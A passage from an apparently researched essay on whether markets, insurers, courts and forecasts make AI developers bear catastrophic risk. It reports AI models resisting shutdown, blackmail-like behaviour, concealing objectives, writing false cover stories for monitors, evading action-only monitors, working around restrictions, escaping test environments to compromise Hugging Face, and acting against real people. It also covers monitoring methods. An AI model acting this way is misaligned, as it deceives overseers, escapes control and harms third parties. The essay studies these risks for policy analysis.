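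Earlier research that Maréchal and colleagues review suggests why firms may feel little pressure. In a dataset of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, the average cost was $6 million but the median was only $170,000, about what a firm typically spends on computer security in a year. A manager who judged by the typical incident would spend little to prevent the rare, very expensive ones.

Another limit of event studies, which matters more for catastrophe, is that they measure only shareholders' losses. An incident that does terrible harm to outsiders but costs the company nothing will show an abnormal return of zero. Event studies also detect only surprises. If investors already expected a company to have a bad incident every year, its share price would reflect that in advance and would barely move when one happened.

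Researchers have begun to study how share prices reflect AI in general. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) estimates each firm's "AI beta", which is how strongly its shares move with a common AI factor after allowing for the wider market. High-beta firms earned high returns over the period studied, and the paper compares them with low-beta firms around the release of major models by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers. The results suggest that AI beta measures sensitivity to important AI developments.

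That measures exposure to progress, and it can't separate progress from danger, because a more capable model may be both more profitable and more dangerous. If a release adds 3% to a firm's value through expected profits and subtracts 1% for the added risk, researchers will see only a 2% rise and won't be able to isolate the 1% loss.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In September 2026, while Anthropic's lawyers were still preparing its share sale, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a mock version of the risk factors, which began by warning that the company's products might bring down civilisation. The real filing, a month later, was fairly similar. Ortutay counted risk factors on 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. At 69,800 words, the warnings were more than four times as long as those in Meta's filing, according to Mills.

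The length of a prospectus's risk section is poor evidence of how worried a company is, because investors can sue if it leaves out an important risk, which gives lawyers a strong reason to list too many. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and presenting most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He also thinks it understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company.

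Even so, some of the warnings are unusually specific. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also disclosed behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts by models to resist being shut down, and acknowledged that capabilities might advance faster than it could develop and test the safety measures to match.

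According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also warned that it may delay a model, restrict it or decide never to release it if tests show a need for more work, and that such decisions could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. The company therefore warned investors that they could lose money if it was too careless or too careful.

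The US government, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on how its models could be used. Anthropic would not allow their use for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. The same department had signed with xAI only days after a scandal over xAI's chatbot. Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The limits in dispute covered particular uses of AI rather than the danger of a misaligned system.

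The prospectus mentions rivals mainly as a reason to move quickly. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's central plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if that plan fails. Anthropic warned that this same activity could undermine its safety research and introduce flaws into later models.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that the company had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. The sceptics Krudy quotes objected to the price, the uncertain size of the market and the habit of buying newly listed shares. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, described worries about volatile markets, a possible crackdown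 by Congress and growing public hostility to AI. A serious accident would make the last two worse, so the share price may reflect some of the danger through them.

The final price could include a discount for catastrophe that no one can detect, so it doesn't show that investors put the risk at zero. If they believed there was a 5% chance that an accident would wipe out the company, that would lower its value by 5%, or about $75 billion. That is less than the $90 billion represented by the $5 gap between the top of the expected range and the final price.

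The listing increased what Anthropic has to lose. Anthropic (2026) reports that it sold 956 million new shares for about $79 billion before fees, adding to the $131 billion it already held. A court could now make it pay for a much larger accident than before. But the company has also signed deals to spend about $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within a year, so much of the cash may be gone by the time any victims sue.

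Its shareholders have more at stake than its cash. If an incident cut the company's value by 1.3%, like the average data breach, they would lose about $20 billion. If it cut the value by 21%, like the average incident at the five financial firms, they would lose about $316 billion. In the base case, where the believed risk is 5%, the firm waits only if its own loss is above 70. The two studies therefore imply opposite decisions. (A company this large would also gain more than the base case's 10 from going ahead, which would raise the loss needed to stop it.)

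Outside shareholders in Anthropic have little power to demand caution. They can sell their shares if they think the company is reckless, but they can't replace the people in charge. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a company controlled by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of its board. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

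### What insurers cover

Insurers have started seeking to exclude AI risks from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for any use of AI, to add to policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to use similar exclusions.

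Since 2025, however, some insurers have sold companies cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses when a chatbot performs worse than promised. This works when failures are small, frequent and unconnected, because insurers can then estimate how many there will be. A flawed model used by thousands of companies could produce thousands of claims on the same day, which would be much harder to insure.

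Developers have bought little insurance for their size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for AI risks, less than a sixth of the $2 billion minimum in Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident might be too large for any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", and that insurers might also lack the expertise.

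Some costs are rising in the meantime. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed higher prices for directors' liability insurance, and it also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate someone for losses without a fixed limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). An indemnity does make the developer pay for risk, because it moves a loss back to the developer. But companies get indemnities by negotiating contracts, which bystanders can't do.

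An insurance exclusion for AI can either weaken or strengthen the pressure on developers to reduce risk. It removes an insurer who might have inspected the developer, but it also leaves the businesses that use AI to bear more of their own losses. Those businesses may become choosier about which models they buy, though nobody has shown yet that they do.

### What courts have awarded

Courts have been more willing than insurers to put a dollar figure on AI harm when someone can trace the harm to a product. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a 2019 crash, holding the driver mainly responsible. The car, which was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, had killed a woman standing beside a parked car and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The company said it would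 appeal.

The victims were bystanders, the people markets protect least, so the verdict shows that a court can make a company pay for an externality. But the verdict took six years, and $243 million was around 0.02% of Tesla's market value at the time.

Chatbot cases have moved faster but provide less evidence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI, a company that offers AI companions, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech, which would have been a strong defence. In November the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms.

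The lawsuits seem to have changed the product, since Character.AI stopped offering part of its service to one group of users. But other developers can learn very little from a private settlement about what the same mistake would cost them, and a settlement does not resolve the legal question.

The largest of these payments settled a copyright claim, not a claim about a dangerous system. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works at about $3,000 each, and Anthropic's insurance did not pay for all of it. This kind of harm is easy to price because the owners are known, the copies can be counted, and American copyright law sets a range of damages for each work even if the owner can't prove a loss.

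In the decision rule, $1.5 billion is a small loss. A developer in the base case that expected to lose no more than that in an accident would accept a risk of up to 4/(10 + 1.5), or about 35%. A real catastrophe would presumably cost it much more, but nothing the courts had imposed in these cases comes near the $70 billion loss that would make the firm wait at a risk of 5%.

### Harms without a price

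The companies that paid heavily had visibly harmed people who could identify who was responsible, and usually some institution could stop the product or add up the damage. Frequent harms are also easier to insure against and to remember. An AI system that quietly weakens a company's safety research, or gives someone a little help with a weapon, may do harm that nobody connects to its developer. A catastrophe would be visible, but insurers and courts would lack the earlier claims they normally use to set premiums and damages.

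The risk of human extinction gives investors no reason to mark down an AI company's shares more than a supermarket's, because extinction would make both worthless. Nor can investors profit from predicting extinction correctly, since they would not be alive to collect.

Interest rates might contain better evidence, as the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have argued. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher interest. In the simplest version of the theory, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to interest rates after inflation. But a rise would be hard to interpret, because rates would also go up if people believed AI was about to make everyone much richer, and government borrowing affects them too. A rise would also reflect what savers believe about humanity's prospects, not whether any developer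 has to pay for endangering people.

Better records would resolve much of the uncertainty about smaller disasters, but current records are sparse. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of financial regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors involving AI systems since 2010, none of which appeared in any of four well-known AI incident databases. The paper's own database includes 2,999 artificial incidents, generated by a model because there were so few real cases. These may help test the software, but they can't show what a real incident costs.

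A useful register would list each incident's date, developer and total harm, along with what the developer eventually paid, including private settlements. Dividing the payment by the harm would give the share that developers bear, and researchers could check whether that share falls as the harm grows. Chakravorti proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus about risks to the public, which could supply some of the missing information. Developers would also have to report near misses, because otherwise the register would include only accidents they couldn't hide.

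Anthropic's stock market listing provides another test, because researchers can now measure how its share price responds when one of its models misbehaves or when the company holds back. In November, for example, it delayed training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If the shares fall more after delays than after incidents, investors are pushing the company towards risk. A handful of such events would prove little, for the same reasons as the study of five financial firms, but more will follow.

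The most direct evidence would come from a market in the risk itself. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds, which pay buyers extra interest but lose their value if a disaster such as a hurricane does more than a set amount of damage. An AI developer could sell a similar bond that became worthless if its systems caused more than $10 billion in harm. If buyers demanded five percentage points of extra interest a year, that would imply they put the yearly risk at no more than about 5%, since investors normally also want some compensation for bearing risk. A careful developer could borrow at a lower interest rate than a reckless one, and the difference would be public. The bond would have to cover harms well short of extinction, because buyers would have no financial reason to demand extra interest for a loss they would not live to bear.

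## Evidence: how well do developers estimate the danger?

A firm that builds a dangerous system may not realise how dangerous it is, or it may know and build it anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell which, but the remedies differ. Suppose two firms both face a true risk of 5%. The first goes ahead because it believes the risk is 1%. The second estimates the risk correctly but goes ahead because rivals have cut the value of waiting from 6 to 3. Good evidence that the risk is 5% would stop the first firm but not the second. Liability works better on the second, which would stop if its own loss were above 130, while the first would stop only if its loss were above 390.

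### The Space Shuttle

NASA staff's estimates of the danger of shuttle flights are unusually well documented. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

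NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, which is about 1 loss in 68 flights. If the true risk per flight was 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million.

Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle's flight record was too short to show how high the risk was. Even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. But a safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on Challenger, and counted 121 failures. Feynman thought that with great care engineers might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that with a crew on board the chance of success was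 "necessarily very close to 1.0".

The engineers disagreed among themselves too. NASA's managers put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, and the engineers who reported to them put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engine, said 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Technical knowledge alone evidently didn't produce agreement, and engineers at the company selling the engine estimated a risk about 33 times lower than NASA's own engineers did.

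Feynman describes how officials stayed confident despite repeated warnings. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case by a third of their radius. A seal had to erode by a whole radius before it failed, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three", even though the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. When cracks appeared in the engines' turbine blades, NASA changed its definition of failure from a cracked blade to a broken one, which meant that no engine had ever failed under the new definition.

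The people responsible for the shuttle's flight software did much better. A separate group tested each program as a hostile customer might, and treated every error as very serious. Feynman found no sign that this group had gradually fooled itself, although it worked for the same agency under the same launch schedule. This is probably the most useful part of the appendix for anyone who thinks AI developers misjudge the danger, because it suggests that procedures can correct such misjudgments.

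Feynman never settled whether the managers believed their own figure. They may have quoted it to keep government money coming, or they may have been sincere but badly out of touch with their engineers. Columbia was later lost after a piece of insulating foam damaged it. *Feynman’s Challenger appendix*, a blog post, argues that in both cases engineers recognised how serious the problem was and managers dismissed their expertise.

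### The odds that developers give

Unlike NASA's managers, some AI developers say openly that the danger is high. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, confirmed that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, according to Fortune (2026).

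Others have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes older ones from Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The table compares these estimates with results from the largest survey to ask researchers for a probability of extinction and from a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

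| Who | When | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | No limit | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | No limit | 20% |
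| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving | By October 2026 | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |

These figures are less comparable than they look. If the risk is spread evenly over time, 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, while 70% in three years is about 33% a year. Amodei's figure has no time frame and includes disasters short of extinction. People who volunteer a number in public may not be typical of their colleagues.

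Surveys reach more typical people, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. The 2023 survey asked about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received that version gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. When the organisers of the public event, at Harvard, asked their audience a similar question, the average answer was 50.5%. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried about it than most.

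A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models, and found much less alarm (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Of these researchers, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% thought the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). Existential threats were not the main answer when the survey asked what worried them most about AI (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). These results are consistent with the 5% median, because someone can put extinction at 5%, worry more about misinformation, and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

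More recent surveys suggest greater concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts surveyed in late 2025 thought that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so most of these would be far smaller than extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

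*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that language models answered 10% when asked the 2023 question word for word. Their answer is hardly an independent estimate, because they learned from what people have written on the subject.

The disagreement is wider than at NASA, where the highest estimate was about a thousand times the lowest. In the 2022 tournament, excluding a few people who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers on extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%, so some of these people must be very wrong.

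### Knowing about the danger and acting on it

Developers' estimates are strong evidence that they aren't simply unaware of the danger, since anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has heard about the problem. People may exaggerate the danger to make their technology sound powerful, but Coxon gave up a job to issue the warning and said that executives express more fear in private than to the press.

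But even a developer with a high estimate of the risk from AI in general may still approve any particular system. Suppose that leading companies release 30 major systems over the next decade, and that the risk for the whole decade is 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35% per system. The developer in the base case will accept roughly ten times that much, so it could approve all 30 without contradicting its estimate.

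However, Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger considers the danger from existing models "low" and worries about future systems that could improve themselves. If the whole 10% came from two of the 30 systems, each would carry a risk of about 5%, and the developer in the base case should refuse to build either, but it would have to recognise them in time.

The people who give these estimates often aren't the ones who make the decision, either. Some NASA engineers knew roughly how dangerous the shuttle was, but NASA flew it anyway. On November 24, 2026, Mills reported something similar at Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be made public safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or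 control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees at several companies said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety.

Those last two complaints imply different problems. Better evidence might change the decisions of an executive who is out of touch, because their believed risk, q, is too low, but an executive who chooses profit may already have q exactly right.

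OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility "starts in training" and includes its own use of models, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. In the parts of the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the models are hard to control.

Two dozen anonymous sources are a small share of the staff at two large companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The division between staff and management is also less clear than it was at NASA. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. They also wrote that each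 company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so their explanation was competition rather than ignorance of the danger.

Some people have changed their minds about the danger as the technology improved. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He announced this as he joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

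### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can check these probabilities yet, but the same kinds of people have also made predictions about AI progress that can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

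The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with $1 million prizes each, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Mills reported that by late November, an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, using an unreleased model.

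Todd also scored his own forecasts, which had been bolder than most. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI actually reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had put only a 7% chance on AI solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He thinks he went wrong by expecting progress to fall back towards its slower pre-2024 trend, and by not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

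Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her "no matter how often I update my predictions". Unbiased forecasts should err in both directions, so a forecaster who keeps being surprised in the same direction hasn't adjusted enough.

Underestimating progress differs from underestimating danger. A developer whose system turns out more capable than expected may earn more, but it also has less time to prepare. If it planned on three years of safety research before reaching some dangerous ability, and gets there in one, it will have to wait longer or proceed with less research than it thought necessary. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, seems to think this has happened. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that recent progress has "outpaced several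 practices used to manage risk".

Todd's results also give some reason to discount the superforecasters' 0.38%, since people who expected AI to advance slowly would naturally see less danger in it. Expecting slow progress can't fully explain the low figure, because the forecasts ran to 2100, and the superforecasters may doubt that even a very capable AI could kill everyone. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far, even though AI's abilities arrived earlier than they expected.

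Company leaders seem to predict fairly well, and better than outsiders, what their systems will soon be able to do, so they probably have some ability to judge risk too. But predicting that a model will pass a test is a different skill from predicting how it will behave when nobody is testing it.

### Incidents that came to light late

A developer that can't see what its systems do will underestimate how often they misbehave. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading the second model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. AISI had predicted earlier that year that these properties would erode, and in December it reported that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

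AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the main changes. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Some of Mills's sources went further, saying that the strongest internal models sometimes wrote a false "cover story" for whoever was monitoring them.

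Weaker monitoring can make a worsening problem look stable. If a developer's monitors catch 80% of serious incidents one year and 40% the next, and it records eight incidents each year, the true number has risen from 10 to 20.

Late detection has a similar effect. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, so it did little damage, but they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in October.

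A two-month delay in finding incidents matters more when they are becoming more common. If incidents double every three months and take two months to find, the developer knows of only about 63% of those that have already happened. The false tip was also on someone else's website, where it could draw a complaint from the police department. If a model quietly spoiled some of its developer's safety research, no outside party would be there to complain.

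Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Other organisations had similar surprises. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists intrusions by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta into other organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

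Even AISI, whose job is to judge these risks, had an incident of its own. During one of its cybersecurity tests, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

This is the best available evidence that developers underestimate some risks. An organisation that removes its agents' internet access after an accident has presumably concluded that it misjudged something. In each case, though, the organisation discovered its mistake and changed its behaviour before anything terrible happened, whereas NASA kept flying after it saw the damaged seals.

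### Predictions that someone could score

Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If AI has not killed everyone by September 2036, Hubinger's estimate, taken as exactly 10%, will score 0.01, and an estimate of 1% will score 0.0001. The 1% estimate will look more accurate even if the true probability was 10%.

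This kind of luck averages out over many predictions, but not over a single one. Surviving a decade is 99% likely if the risk per decade is 1%, and 90% likely if it is 10%, so each safe decade favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. At that rate, it would take more than 300 years of survival to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and the technology would have to stay equally dangerous throughout.

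Conditional estimates are even harder to check. Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so if governments intervene, nobody will learn whether he was right.

Predictions about progress are much easier to score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions two. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which also counts software improvements, would triple by 2029. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that repeatedly surveys the same experts for dated forecasts like these, so it can eventually show who tends to be right.

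Developers could make similar predictions about safety. Before testing a new model, a company could write down the probability that the model will act outside its permissions, how many serious incidents it expects in the next three months, and how long each will take to detect. Of a hundred events given a 10% probability, about ten should happen, give or take three. If 25 happen, the company learns without a catastrophe that it is underestimating these risks.

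It could also ask managers and engineers separately. A gap like the one at NASA would be visible immediately, before anyone knew who was right. Outside forecasts are also cheap, since AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Researchers don't yet know how well that success carries over to less ordinary questions, such as conditional ones.

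Developers who predict small incidents well might still misjudge the risk of catastrophe, because a system might be hiding its aims. They can partly test for this by instructing a model to misbehave in secret and predicting how often their monitors will catch it. This measures the monitors directly rather than treating a lack of incidents as evidence of safety, but a model misbehaving on instructions may be easier to catch than one with its own reasons to hide.

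## Evidence: do rivals change what developers do about safety?

The race models predict that a developer will take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind or careless. Researchers have begun to test this on volunteers. The companies' written safety rules and the dates when they launched or held back AI models also provide evidence.

### Strangers in a race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moved the company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, and it also earned more points immediately:

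| Points per round | The rival plays safe | The rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| The player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who had moved further won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen it in every round.

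The results didn't support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. People in the 90% group played no more safely than people in the 60% group, and people's scores on a test of risk appetite didn't predict their choices. Unsafe choices were common in every group.

The payoffs may explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe every round gets 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who cuts corners once wins the whole prize and gets 110.4 points if there is no setback. Even in the group with a 90% maximum risk, one unsafe step carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so cutting corners once is worth about 99 points on average.

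The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted, using 2,888 choices by 338 people from 172 pairs. People tended to copy their opponents. When a player had just played safe in a level race, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of playing unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead multiplied their odds of an unsafe choice by about 0.74, so people who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that being ahead slightly increased the odds of another unsafe choice.

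The rules also let a player get ahead only by choosing unsafe development more often than the opponent. A player who is one step ahead has made two more unsafe choices and so has built up more risk. Leaders may have played safe to protect their winnings rather than because they felt less pressure.

The experiment shows that people often respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. It can't show that rivalry makes people act less safely overall, because every player had a rival. People playing alone for the same rewards might have taken just as many risks. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who caused them, whereas an AI company can endanger its rivals and the public. And a company's decisions involve engineers, lawyers and a board, who have more to lose than points in a game.

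### What the safety frameworks allow

The largest developers each publish a safety framework, a voluntary document that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions the company will take if it does. In the framework, the company also states how it will respond to a careless rival.

| Company | What a rival does | How the company may respond | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
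| Anthropic, July 2026 | Builds a similar model without strong safeguards | Continue, because its promises to delay don't cover this case | None, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Makes a similar model public with few safeguards | Treat its own release as adding little risk | The rule covers misuse by outsiders |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires the company to share information that supports its claim to be safer than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. Still, the clause is the easiest of the three rules for outsiders to check, because OpenAI has promised to announce any use of it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

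Google DeepMind's staff consider rivals when they decide whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that one more release probably adds little danger if similar models with few safeguards are already public. The company can also accept its protection against model theft as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, which is a low standard if the whole industry has weak security.

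Google DeepMind attaches none of OpenAI's conditions to this reasoning. A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, praises other parts of the April update but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with little outside accountability (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

The argument that one more release adds little risk is reasonable for misuse, because a criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from an unguarded model gains little from a second one. The argument is much weaker for misaligned systems, because each company's model could fail in its own way. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this difference. It counts rivals' safeguards when it decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, but leaves them out of the equivalent test for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers both kinds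 of danger.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's rules have changed the most. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version broadened the exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, while acknowledging the danger and pressing the US government to regulate.

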